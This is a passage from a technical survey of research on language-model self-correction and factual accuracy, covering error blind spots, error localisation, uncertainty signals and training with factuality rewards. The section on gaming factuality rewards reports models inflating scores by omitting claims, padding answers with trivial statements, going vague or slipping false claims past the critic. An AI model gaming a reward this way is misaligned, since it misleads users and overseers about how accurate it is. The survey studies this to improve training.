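$$B = 1-\frac{P(\text{right answer} \mid \text{error in the model's own text})}{P(\text{right answer} \mid \text{same error in the user's message})}.$$

On school mathematics problems, Llama-3.1-8B reached the right answer 65.2% of the time when an error appeared to be the user's, but 1.9% of the time when the same error appeared to be its own. This relative drop in accuracy, called the blind spot, was 97%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across three tests and 14 open models without special training in reasoning. Among commercial models, it was 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

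Tsui then added the word "Wait" after the error in the model's own text. The table shows the average share of correct final answers.

| Test | Error in own text | Error in user's message | Own text, then "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions, such as 1 + 1 | 49.9% | 91.0% | 95.7% |
| School mathematics with planted errors | 18.3% | 88.1% | 79.6% |
| Harder mathematics with errors from real model output | 20.0% | 62.0% | 50.4% |

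Adding "Wait" shrank the blind spot by 89.3% on average. "But" and "However" also worked, though less well. Tsui traces the problem to training data. Ordinary collections of example conversations contain almost no passages in which a writer makes a mistake and then corrects it, while the data for reasoning models contain many. Reasoning models showed little or no blind spot. "Wait" probably works because a correction is likely to follow it. DeepSeek-V3 averaged 57% on the tests without "Wait" and 90% with it, close to the 91% of its reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-R1.

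This is good evidence that models often fail to use knowledge they have, but it does not show that "Wait" is a remedy. Every item in the benchmark contained an error, so the experiment could not measure how often "Wait" would make a model change a right answer to a wrong one. Yang and colleagues tried a similar prompt, "Are you sure?", and it lowered accuracy. Tsui also points out that the 64.5% figure applies to planted errors and does not estimate how often models miss their own.

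The effect was much smaller for real errors. Tsui took factual mistakes that two small models had made and presented them as the user's. Qwen2.5-7B corrected 5.3% of its 76 errors and Llama-3.1-8B corrected 10.8% of its 130. The rates were similarly low for the models' own mathematical errors. The models were therefore able to correct at least that share of their mistakes. The rest are ambiguous, since a model that fails to correct an error both as its own and as the user's may lack the knowledge or may have failed twice to apply it. For recalled facts, ignorance is the simpler explanation, because a prompt to check can lead a model to work out that 1 + 1 is 2 but cannot supply a person's profession if the model never learned it.

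In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to AI agents, which work through a task in several steps and keep notes of their reasoning. The researchers inserted a false intermediate claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into an agent's notes and kept only the tasks on which the agent failed to correct it unprompted. They then asked the agent to audit its reasoning. In some versions, they also repeated the claim word for word as a message from the user, the output of a calculator or an entry in the system's memory.

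A second model judged whether the agent explicitly named the claim and rejected it. In 10 of 12 model-task combinations, at least one of the new labels significantly raised the rate of explicit rejection, by 23 to 93 percentage points. Across 30 arithmetic tasks, Llama-3.3-70B never rejected the claim when it appeared only in the agent's own notes, but rejected it 86.7% of the time when it also appeared as a memory entry. Repetition alone does not explain the effect, because a second copy in the agent's own notes raised the rate for Qwen2.5-72B by only 6.7 points, compared with 53.3 for a memory entry.

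None of the new labels significantly changed how often the final answers were right, however. With the audit instruction alone, the two largest open models reached the right answer in 70% to 77% of the arithmetic tasks by silently redoing the sum and ignoring the false claim. With the memory label that worked so well on Llama-3.3-70B, that share fell from 70% to 56.7%, which with 30 tasks could be chance. Chen and colleagues describe relabelling as a way to expose errors that does not improve final accuracy. Exposing errors can still be useful, for instance when a person or another program will read the agent's notes. The study used arithmetic and logic tasks that agents had already failed, though, so the gains do not carry over directly to false biographies.

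The two studies differ over what matters most. Chen and colleagues regard the word "Wait" as incidental, because a user message containing only the claim usually worked at least as well as one that began with "Wait". But they put "Wait" in the user's message, while Tsui put it in the model's own text, so the studies tested different things. Tsui also looked inside two models and found that adding "Wait" hardly moved their internal state towards the one produced by an error from the user. The two effects may therefore both be real but separate.

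A new label can also make a model more likely to accept a false claim. By default, agents adopted a false claim from an outside source at most 3.3% of the time. When Chen and colleagues added a sentence telling one model to treat its memory as true and not to verify it, that model's rate rose to 70%.

### Finding where the error is

A critic that only rejects an answer leaves the refiner to guess what to change. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues were the first to state clearly that locating the error is the bottleneck, in their 2024 paper *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them given the error location*. According to Samanta and colleagues, the paper found that models could not reliably locate mistakes in reasoning, but could correct them when someone who knew the answer showed them where the mistakes were.

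Samanta and colleagues add that models' ability to correct an error once it has been located is perhaps unsurprising. If a solution goes wrong at its sixth step, a model that restarts after the fifth needs only the ability it used to write the solution. Whether the model can find the faulty step by itself is a harder question, and they suspected that the form of the text was part of the difficulty. Ordinary step-by-step reasoning has no clear divisions, so they prompted models to write one complete thought at a time, as numbered steps. When a solution was wrong, the model named the first faulty step, the system deleted that step and everything after it, and the model continued from the last good step.

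When models chose where to cut these numbered solutions and restart, they kept only sound reasoning 60–80% of the time. In ordinary running text, they did so 30–45% of the time, because they tended to choose a passage after the first mistake. Restarts from sound reasoning produced a right answer two to four times as often as restarts from reasoning that still contained an error, as one would expect if errors propagate.

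With oracle labels, the full method raised accuracy by 20–40% over ordinary step-by-step reasoning, but this gain is better evidence of the ability to locate and repair errors than of the improvement a user would get. The reference labels for the "first error" are also imperfect, because they came from three stronger models that agreed on the exact step in only 51% of the solutions and to within one step in 74%. The larger models' choices clustered around the reference step, so they were not simply choosing the first step every time, which could also have scored well.

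Tyen and colleagues' conclusion therefore needs some revision. Models can often locate errors in reasoning when the text has clear steps and the answer is already known to be wrong. In factual text, the claims often don't depend on one another. For example, Verstraken's birth in Ghent does not follow from her profession, so a text can be wrong about one and right about the other. Numbering the sentences would help a critic refer to a claim, but it would not supply the knowledge needed to identify the false one.

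### From a located error to a repair

The third premise may not hold even when a model is told exactly where its error is. In *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind FActScore, built a detector called TokenHD that gives every token in a text a probability of belonging to an error. In one experiment, they gave GPT-4o-mini back its wrong solutions to mathematics problems, told it that they were wrong and allowed it up to three attempts. In some versions of the experiment, they also marked the suspected errors.

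| Hint | Corrected at the first attempt | Corrected within three attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None, beyond being told that the answer is wrong | 8.5% | 16.9% |
| Suspect paragraphs marked | 8.9% | 19.1% |
| Suspect tokens marked by TokenHD | 11.4% | 19.9% |
| Errors marked by much stronger models | 14.4% | 20.3% |

With TokenHD's markings, the model reached 98% of the result it achieved with the best markings, but it reached 83% with none. Good markings mainly helped it succeed sooner. Even with the best ones, it failed to repair four errors in five, so locating errors was not the main obstacle here. Tyen and colleagues' tasks included puzzles with simple steps, such as tracking objects that people swap. In harder mathematics, a model may identify exactly which line is wrong and still be unable to correct it.

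A wrong hint about where an error lies can be worse than no hint. In Li's experiment, each model named the step where it thought its own solution went wrong, then tried again using that hint. With the hint, the share of errors corrected fell from 26.8% to 15.5% for GPT-3.5 and from 29.1% to 12.8% for Claude 3 Haiku. According to the paper's abstract, hints hurt all three models, but in the results DeepSeek-Chat improved from 5 to 8 corrections out of 30, a sample too small to show whether hints help or hurt it. A model that follows a wrong hint reworks a correct step and may carry the real error into the new solution.

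Li's figures also show that a model can correct an error without recognising it. Claude 3 Haiku flagged only 15 of its 148 wrong solutions but corrected 43 when Li asked it to verify its work and fix any errors. It probably just solved many of the problems again and got them right. GPT-3.5 flagged 137 of its 168 wrong solutions but corrected only 45. The correction rate therefore doesn't measure how well a model recognises its errors, and simply solving the problems again might have corrected as many.

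A model may recognise an error without being able to correct it, especially when the error is in a recalled fact. If it correctly rejects one answer to a yes-or-no question, the other must be right. But if it correctly rejects 3 July as someone's birthday, 364 dates remain. Unless it has some memory of the true date, another guess will almost certainly be wrong too, so the most it can usefully do is retract its answer.

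### Signals of doubt

The methods described so far rely on written critiques. Researchers can also look for numerical signs that a model is unsure. These are especially attractive for recalled facts, which can't be checked by redoing a calculation.

The simplest sign of a possible error is a low token probability. If a model gives the word "marine" a probability of only 20% when it reaches Verstraken's profession, the choice was close to a guess. But token probability measures how likely the next piece of text is, not whether the claim is true. The probability may be split between "marine biologist", "oceanographer" and "expert on sea life", so that each looks doubtful even though the model consistently produces the same idea. A false word can also get a high probability because it fits an earlier mistake. Once the model has wrongly written "marine", "biologist" is nearly certain to follow.

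Another approach is to ask the model how sure it is, either as a percentage or by asking whether its answer is true and reading off the probability of "yes". To be useful, the stated confidence should be calibrated, meaning that about 70% of answers given with 70% confidence are right. Spontaneous hedges fall well short of this, since most wrong answers in *Wrong with Confidence* had none. Asking directly works somewhat better, at least on reasoning problems. In Samanta and colleagues' study of such problems, single verdicts flagged about two-thirds of wrong answers and a third of right ones.

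A third sign of error is disagreement among a model's answers to the same request. SelfCheckGPT, which Manakul, Liusie and Gales introduced in 2023, has the model answer a request several times and compares each sentence of the original answer with the new ones. If one answer says a biologist studies coral, another says mosses and a third says beetles, the field given in the original answer is probably a guess. The method needs only the model's text, so it also works with commercial models whose internals are not public.

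Semantic entropy turns disagreement into a number while ignoring differences of wording. The procedure groups sampled answers that mean the same thing. If a share $p_k$ of the samples falls into group $k$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k.$$

DeepSeek-V3 gave Kalai and colleagues three different birthdays, so the entropy of its answers is $H = \ln 3 \approx 1.10$, the highest possible value for three samples. $H$ is about 0.33 if nine answers in ten agree, and zero if all ten agree. The procedure would put "marine biologist" and "oceanographer" in one group or two, depending on how strictly it compares meanings.

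Agreement among a model's answers can be a poor guide to whether they are correct. Min and colleagues, the TokenHD team, took the mathematics problems that GPT-4o-mini had got wrong and sampled ten new solutions to each. At least one of the ten was right for 56.4% of the problems, but the most common answer was right for only 25.8%. Even when the model found the right answer, the most common one was wrong more than half the time. Choosing the solution by TokenHD's scores gave the right answer for 35.2% of the problems. Choosing the most common answer would work better on a full set of problems, since this test used only those the model had already failed, but those are the cases in which an error signal has to work.

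Finally, a probe looks for signs of error in a model's internal activations rather than its text. Researchers record the activations as the model processes statements they have labelled true or false, then train a small classifier to tell the two apart. If the activations differ between a firm memory and a guess, the probe may detect the difference even when the text sounds equally sure, possibly early enough to trigger an edit while the model is still writing. It can only detect information that the activations contain in a form a small classifier can read. Chen and colleagues ran a related test, training a probe to predict from a model's final layer whether the model would explicitly reject a planted error. The probe was right 57.3% of the time, no better than always predicting the more common outcome. They used only 30 tasks and did not test for falsehood directly, so the result is weak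 evidence against probes in general.

TokenHD, by contrast, is a separate model that reads the finished text without access to the internal state of the model that wrote it. Four other models marked errors in GPT-4o-mini's mathematics solutions, and the researchers trained small Qwen3 models to reproduce a weighted combination of the marks. They report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen incorrect token gets a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Measured against errors marked by GPT-5 and o3, the largest version scored between 0.87 and 0.90 on four mathematics benchmarks. OpenAI's o4-mini, asked to mark errors directly, scored between 0.79 and 0.85. AUROC slightly favours TokenHD because its scores are graded, while o4-mini's marks are binary.

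The detector performed worse on unfamiliar material. It scored 65 out of 100 on one set of mathematics solutions by GPT-4o-mini, on a scale that combines the share of flagged tokens that are wrong with the share of wrong tokens flagged. It scored 41 on solutions to the same problems by another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, and between 41 and 49 on GPT-4o-mini's computer programs. Adding programs to the training data raised the last two figures, for programs, to 70 and 74. A detector of this kind learns what errors look like in the texts it has seen. Reasoning errors are often visible in the text, since a line of algebra may fail to follow from the one before, but a factual claim such as "born in Ghent in 1931" looks the same whether it is true or false.

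Confident, repeated errors are the hardest for any of these signals to detect. Suppose a widely copied web page confuses Verstraken with a marine biologist of the same surname, and the model learned her profession from those copies. It gives "marine" a high probability, reports high confidence and writes "marine biologist" in all ten samples, so the semantic entropy is zero. Its internal state may well resemble its state when it recalls a fact correctly, because it learned both answers in the same way. The signals measure how firmly the model's training supports an answer. Firm support usually indicates a true answer where the training data are mostly right, and weak support exposes guesses such as DeepSeek-V3's birthdays, but the signals cannot expose a falsehood that the model learned well. A second model can catch the error if it learned from better sources, but will probably agree with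 the first if it learned from the same copies.

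## Training a model to make fewer false claims

Developers can use a signal that separates true claims from false ones to guide the revision of an answer, or to train the model to make fewer errors in the first place. Training-time correction repeats a loop in which the model generates several answers to each of many prompts, a critic scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make answers like the high-scoring ones more probable. Depending on what the critic rewards, the same loop can also train a model to revise its answers or to respond "I don't know". After training, the model answers in a single pass without the critic, which takes less computation than running extra rounds of checking.

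### Three ways to update the weights

The simplest update is to fine-tune the model on its own best answers. Let $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ be the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ writes the answer $y$ to the prompt $x$, and let $y^+$ be an answer that the critic scored highly. Training then minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x),$$

which makes that answer more probable. STaR, a self-training method that Zelikman and colleagues introduced in 2022, applied this to reasoning. A model worked through problems with known answers, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the solutions that ended correctly, then repeated the process. When the model failed a problem, they showed it the right answer and asked for reasoning that led there.

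Filtering throws away the bad answers, although they contain information about what to avoid. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which dates from 2023, uses pairs made up of a better answer $y_w$ and a worse answer $y_l$. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{DPO} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_l \mid x)}\right).$$

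Here $\pi_{ref}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before training, $\sigma$ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a constant. Each fraction is the factor by which training has changed the probability of an answer. The loss depends only on the ratio of the two factors, and it falls when the factor for the better answer grows relative to the factor for the worse one. Before training, both factors are 1 and the loss is 0.693. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the better answer and halves that of the worse, the loss drops to 0.626. The loss can also fall while both answers become less probable, as long as the probability of the worse one falls by a larger factor.

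Reinforcement learning replaces pairs with a numerical reward $r(x,y)$ for each answer. The usual objective is to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{ref}),$$

which is the average reward minus a penalty, called the KL penalty, that grows as the model moves away from its original behaviour. DPO comes from the same objective. The model that maximises it gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_{ref}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, so the log-fractions in the DPO loss stand in for rewards.

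Most of the recent work uses an algorithm called GRPO, which samples a group of answers to the same prompt and compares each reward with the group's average:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

If two of eight answers get a reward of 1 and the others get 0, the two have an advantage $A_i$ of 1.73 and the other six have −0.58. The update makes the first two more probable and the other six less probable. If all eight get the same reward, the model learns nothing from the prompt. DPO usually trains on a fixed set of answers collected beforehand, whereas GRPO keeps sampling from the current model, so the critic also scores any new kinds of answers the model starts to give during training.

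In their basic forms, all these updates treat an answer as a unit, so a false sentence in the better biography becomes more probable along with the true ones. *Mask-DPO* (2025) avoids this by training only on the correct sentences of the better answer and the incorrect sentences of the worse one.

### What references and confidence can teach

STaR could compare each solution with a known answer, but biographies have no answer key. In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) scored biographies automatically and used the scores to train models with DPO. They sampled ten short biographies for each of 296 well-known people and turned every pair with unequal scores into a training example, up to 45 pairs per person. They tested the models on 59 other people.

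The study compared two critics. FActScore checks each claim against Wikipedia, while the other critic uses only a model's confidence. For the second, GPT-3.5 turned each claim into a question, such as "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?", and Llama-1 answered it 20 times. The claim's score was the share of answers in the largest matching group. The table shows the average number of claims per biography, before and after DPO, for two models with 7 billion parameters each.

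| | True claims | False claims | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1, before | 13.8 | 12.2 | 56.8% |
| Llama-1, Wikipedia as critic | 14.8 | 3.8 | 81.2% |
| Llama-1, confidence as critic | 10.6 | 2.9 | 78.3% |
| Llama-2, before | 12.2 | 5.2 | 70.1% |
| Llama-2, Wikipedia as critic | 17.1 | 2.0 | 89.5% |
| Llama-2, confidence as critic | 11.3 | 2.1 | 84.6% |

When confidence was the critic, the models made fewer false claims but also fewer true ones. Using Wikipedia as the critic increased the number of true claims, by almost five per biography for Llama-2. None of the test subjects appeared in training, so the model can't have learned about their lives from the Wikipedia scores. The extra true claims almost certainly came from knowledge the model already had and now used more often.

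Reference feedback selects among claims the model already sometimes writes, and only on topics that have a good reference text. Suppose the training set included Odile Verstraken, the imaginary botanist, and the model wrote ten biographies of her. If one called her a botanist and the rest called her a marine biologist, a reference critic would score the correct one higher, and training could make "botanist" more probable. If all ten called her a marine biologist, the critic would mark the claim down equally in each, and no pair of biographies would favour "botanist".

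Confidence can be scored on any topic, but the score exposes only guesses. It misses falsehoods the model has learned well, which training may then reinforce. The score also measures only whether the new answers agree with one another, not whether they agree with the biography. If a biography calls Yo-Yo Ma a flautist and all 20 answers say he plays the cello, the false claim still scores 100%.

The choice of critic matters because ordinary preference ratings often reward fluency over accuracy. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rater who prefers a fluent answer naming Sydney as Australia's capital to a bare "Canberra". After standard DPO training on general preference data, five of the paper's seven models gave a larger share of answers with noticeable factual errors. For Qwen2-7B, the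 share rose from 18.2% to 23.8%. The paper's modified method swaps the labels when the preferred answer is false and the rejected one is true, and trains the model to separate true from false answers by a wider margin. This reduced the share to 8.2% for Qwen2-7B, and from 42.4% to 8.4% for Qwen3-8B. The paper reports improvement over every original model, but its figures show that Gemma-2-2B got worse, going from 9.8% to 11.6%. GPT-4o-mini both labelled the training data and judged the results, so part of the gain may be agreement with its mistakes.

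### Rewards for long answers

Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, do well at mathematics but have often been less reliable on facts. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (*Learning to Reason for Factuality*, 2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 had a factual precision of 44.7% across six tests of long answers, compared with 55.0% for DeepSeek-V3, its counterpart without long reasoning. They suspect that reinforcement learning on mathematics and code neglects factual accuracy, so they trained Llama-3.1-8B to reason about factual questions.

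They first fine-tuned the model on the most precise of ten sampled answers to each prompt, then applied GRPO with the reward

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu\,\mathbb{1}(y \succ y_{ref}).$$

$T$ is the number of claims in the answer and $F$ is the number that web searches support, so the first term is close to factual precision. The second term rewards detail. The third term, meant to keep answers relevant, adds $\mu$ if a language model rates the answer above one from the original model. The researchers counted claims with VeriScore, which they sped up from two minutes per answer to under five seconds so that it could run during training.

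The researchers then trained the model with different parts of the reward switched on. The last column shows how often GPT-4o preferred the new model's answers to the original's.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
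| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, little weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, more weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The version with the best precision gave the least useful answers. When asked who Leon Wildes was, one early model said he was an immigration attorney and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The researchers chose precision and relevance for their main model, which made 11.3 fewer unsupported claims and 5.5 more supported claims per answer than the original model. Even if every additional supported claim replaced an unsupported one, about half of the reduction must have come from leaving claims out.

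Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, take a simpler approach, which they call binary retrieval-augmented reward. A search finds passages relevant to the answer, and a second model, Qwen3-32B, compares the whole answer with them in one step:

$$r(x,y)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if it finds no contradiction,}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

An answer with even one contradiction earns no reward. An admission of ignorance earns 1, because it contradicts nothing. The researchers argue that partial credit lets a model gain points through changes of style that happen to score well, and that an all-or-nothing reward prevents this. They trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B with GRPO on questions that real users had put to chatbots, and compared the result with fine-tuning, DPO and two other rewards. The middle columns below give the percentage of wrong claims in biographies,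 or of wrong short answers, for Qwen3-8B. PopQA tests facts about people and things of varying fame, and GPQA is a set of hard science questions. AlpacaEval measures the general quality of answers, so higher is better.

| Training | Biographies | PopQA | GPQA | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2 | 71.2 | 50.0 | 54.7 |
| Fine-tuning on the best of eight answers | 75.3 | 70.4 | 50.0 | 55.7 |
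| DPO | 66.9 | 65.2 | 49.1 | 53.0 |
| Reward for general quality | 80.4 | 68.8 | 48.0 | 55.0 |
| VeriScore reward | 51.7 | 43.6 | 41.1 | 42.2 |
| Binary reward | 45.8 | 26.8 | 28.3 | 53.9 |

The binary reward gave the lowest error rates and almost preserved general quality. Across ten tests of general ability, including mathematics and programming, the average score went from 61.6 to 62.2. On Qwen3-4B, errors in long answers fell from 66.2% to 37.7%. On short questions, wrong answers fell by 44.4 percentage points on PopQA and 21.7 on GPQA, which are relative drops of 62% and 43%. The abstract gives the percentage-point figures as 44.4% and 21.7% fewer incorrect answers.

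Nearly all of this improvement came from leaving out false claims. The average biography shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6, while the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. On PopQA, the trained model declined to answer 55.2% of the questions, and the share it answered correctly fell from about 20% to 18%. When the researchers told it to guess every time, it got 20.6% right, compared with 20.2% before training. The model had learned which claims to withhold but had not become better at supplying true ones. This is still a large benefit for users who would otherwise have believed the false claims.

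These gains have proved hard to reproduce. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Only Say What You Know*, trained five models with both the VeriScore reward and the binary one. Average precision changed by between −2.0 and +2.4 percentage points. On biographies, Qwen3-8B's precision fell from 30.7% to 29.6% with the binary reward, whereas Chen, Asai and colleagues had more than doubled the model's precision. This suggests that success depends heavily on the details of training, but it does not refute the earlier result, because Luo and colleagues were promoting a rival method and used different training questions and judges.

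The paper's own method is a form of filtered fine-tuning. It labels the steps of a model's reasoning as reliable or unreliable, has GPT-5 rewrite the final answer to keep only what the reliable steps support, and trains the model to produce both the labels and the shorter answer. Qwen3-8B's precision rose from 60.2% to 70.8%, but its recall fell from 79.4% to 73.1%. This recall measure gives no credit for true claims beyond a typical number, so it understates how many the longest answers lost. The method also made the final answers of three Qwen3 models 56% to 63% shorter.

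### A cheaper reward from word counts

Checking every sentence with a language model takes up most of the time in this kind of training. The checker may also have the same gaps in knowledge as the trained model, since both learned from similar text. *Beyond Math and Code* (Fan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) replaces the checker with a system called CorVer. A small model extracts a subject and an object from each sentence, and an index returns how often the two occur close together in Wikipedia. For "Odile Verstraken studied mosses", CorVer would count how often her name appears near the word "mosses".

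Such counts were related to accuracy in a hand check of 700 sentences. Only 24% were correct when the subject and object never occurred together, compared with 81% when they occurred together at least 20 times. CorVer gives a sentence a reward of −0.2 for a count of zero, −0.1 for one to four, 0 for five to 19 and +0.1 for 20 or more. This reward applies only to the tokens of that sentence. Every token also receives a reward for a correct final answer, which is important because the counts ignore the relation between subject and object. "Born in Ghent" and "died in Ghent" get the same score for the same person, and a true sentence about a rare pair can score below a false one about a common pair.

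Fan and colleagues trained six models and tested them on five sets of short questions without access to documents. Accuracy rose in all 30 combinations of model and question set. The table gives average accuracy for Llama-3.2-3B, calculated from their ablation results.

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 30.3% |
| Reward for the final answer, no counts | 32.6% |
| Counts, no reward for the final answer | 32.5% |
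| Both, with the counts averaged over the whole answer | 35.5% |
| Both, with the counts applied sentence by sentence | 37.7% |

Combining the two rewards worked better than using either alone, and rewarding individual sentences helped further. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (Li and Ng, 2025) proposed the closest competitor, which adds a correctness reward to the average factuality of the reasoning steps, which a language model judges against evidence. This method reached 33.5% on the same Llama model. On two Qwen3 models, its training averaged ten hours, compared with under two for CorVer.

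Unlike the binary reward, CorVer increases the number of right answers, but it may not reduce the number of false ones. It penalises a refusal as heavily as a wrong answer, which encourages the model to guess when unsure. On SimpleQA, the Llama model's accuracy rose from 2.2% to 3.9%. If the original model had declined many of those questions and the trained one attempted them all, false answers would have increased too. The precision of the model's reasoning rose only from 83.7% to 85.0%, because it stated slightly more supported facts while unsupported ones stayed at about 0.25 per response.

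### How models game a factuality reward

A model can increase its factuality reward without becoming more accurate, most easily by saying less. Suppose each claim has a 90% chance of being true, independently of the others. An answer with 20 claims has a 12% chance of containing no errors, while an answer with five claims has a 59% chance. A reward given only when every claim is true therefore encourages the model to drop claims, even those that are probably true.

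Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *From Refuse to Richness* that rewarding models only for fully supported answers made those answers less complete. They gave Qwen3-4B a reward of 1 if every sentence in its answer was supported and 0 otherwise. The share of fully supported answers rose from 21.4% to 41.2%, but coverage, scored against a checklist written for each question, fell from 45.9% to 33.4%. With a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, coverage fell from 36.4% to 16.3%, and early runs produced much shorter answers within a few updates. When the reward was based on the checklist alone, Qwen3-4B's coverage rose to 54.6%, but only 9.7% of its answers were fully supported. Rewarding a weighted sum of support, coverage and relevance improved on the original model in both respects, with 27.3% of answers fully supported and coverage of 49.9%.

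Chen, Asai and colleagues avoided such a collapse with a similar reward, probably in part because they used a KL penalty, which discourages a model from abandoning the original model's style. In one of their tests, a weak penalty led to short, uninformative answers, and tripling the penalty restored the answers' quality. They also stopped training if a model's score fell by more than 10% on any test of general ability. Wang, Yang and colleagues list no KL penalty among their settings, and their critic rejected both unsupported sentences and those that contradicted the evidence.

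*Baichuan-M3* (2026), a paper on a medical model, points out that when a reward is based on the percentage of claims that are false, a model can improve its score by adding correct but trivial statements. If four of an answer's ten claims are false, its hallucination rate is 40%. Adding ten statements like "patients should follow medical advice" lowers the rate to 20% without correcting any of the false claims. A model can also replace checkable details with vague statements. Chen, Asai and colleagues saw this after training with the VeriScore reward, which made the text more general and superficial. A relevance reward partly counters these problems, and *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds a general quality score and a penalty for excessive length.

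A model can also learn to make false claims that the critic misses. In the binary scheme, a false claim passes if the retrieved passages don't contradict it, so an invented detail about an obscure person is more likely to pass than one about a famous person. The researchers' evaluation was stricter than their reward, since it required positive support and used a different model as judge, which makes their gains more credible. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues also used different models for training and evaluation, but they used the VeriScore procedure for both and acknowledge that no humans checked the results. Tian and colleagues had people check Llama-1's biographies, and these human ratings confirmed the improvement, with accuracy rising from 58.2% before training to 84.6% after. FActScore overestimated accuracy both times, at 66.9% and 92.1%.

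### Facts the model does not know

Fine-tuning a model on true claims can make it hallucinate more if those claims are new to it. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, varied the share of training examples that contained facts new to the model. The model learned these examples much more slowly than those that matched its existing knowledge, and its tendency to hallucinate increased linearly as it learned the new facts.

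If a model knows nothing about Verstraken, a training example that calls her a botanist teaches it that fact, but also teaches it to answer confidently when it doesn't know. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes two explanations from earlier research. One is that models respond to unfamiliar questions by imitating the answers in their unfamiliar training examples. The other is that newly learned answers become more probable even in unrelated contexts, so "botanist" might start to appear in other people's biographies.

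Recent methods therefore train a model on answers it wrote itself, which mostly contain what it already knows. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues prefer a model's own outputs to reference facts partly for this reason. Luo and colleagues told GPT-5 to rewrite the model's answers without adding anything. In a check of 1,000 rewrites, 96% contained only material from the model's original reasoning and answer.

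This precaution reduces the problem without eliminating it, because a model's own answers include lucky guesses. If it guesses a birthday 16 times, it has about a 4% chance of being right at least once. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, GRPO would give a single lucky guess an advantage of 3.9, far more than it gives a correct answer to a question the model usually gets right. The update would then reinforce both a fact the model had not learned and the habit of guessing. Rewarding "I don't know" weakens this effect, provided the model sometimes gives that answer. If it does so 15 times and guesses correctly once, all 16 answers receive the same reward and the guess gets no advantage.

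Training on a model's own answers also limits what it can correct. Wang, Yang and colleagues found that almost none of the biographies Qwen3-4B wrote without reference material were fully supported after training, whichever of their rewards they used. They attribute this to the model's lack of knowledge about the people. The limit matters much less when the prompt contains the information. *KuaFu* (2026) trained a model to answer questions about compressed versions of long user-behaviour records, using a critic that checked its answers against the full text. Over 1,000 test questions, fabrication fell from 33.5% to 4.5%, and the share of fully correct answers rose from 56% to 90%.

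## Training a model to revise its own answers

Training can improve a model's first answers, its ability to revise them, or both. A model has learned to revise if its correction rate rises (it fixes more of its wrong answers) or its corruption rate falls (it makes fewer of its right answers wrong). Many methods meant to teach revision also improve first answers, so the two effects are easy to confuse. Most of this research uses mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers.

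### Why imitating corrections falls short

The obvious way to teach a model to revise is to fine-tune it on examples of revision. Early systems took these examples from human editors or stronger models, and some used a separate model to make the corrections. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) wanted one model to learn from its own output. They first tested two forms of imitation learning with Gemini 1.5 Flash on MATH, a collection of competition math problems.

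In a version of STaR, the model answered each problem twice, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the pairs in which it corrected a wrong answer. In Pair-SFT, they matched wrong answers with right answers to the same problem, whether or not the model had made that correction itself. They also tried adding pairs in which both answers were right, to teach the model when not to change an answer.

At test time, the researchers told the model that its first answer might contain an error, but not whether it did. The table includes Self-Refine, which uses only prompts, and SCoRe, the method the researchers later developed. The paper gives corrections and corruptions as shares of all problems, and the last two columns convert them to the rates used in this report.

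| Training | First answer right | Second answer right | Correction rate | Corruption rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 9.7% | 30.0% |
| None, Self-Refine prompts | 52.8% | 51.8% | 6.8% | 8.0% |
| STaR | 55.4% | 41.2% | 12.1% | 35.4% |
| STaR, with right-to-right pairs | 53.6% | 54.0% | 5.6% | 4.1% |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4% | 54.2% | 11.3% | 6.9% |
| Pair-SFT, with right-to-right pairs | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
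| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 14.5% | 2.3% |

When imitation helped, it was mainly by teaching the model to leave its answers alone. Pair-SFT cut the corruption rate from 30% to 7% but hardly raised the correction rate. When the training data also included right-to-right pairs, the model never changed a wrong answer to a right one or a right answer to a wrong one.

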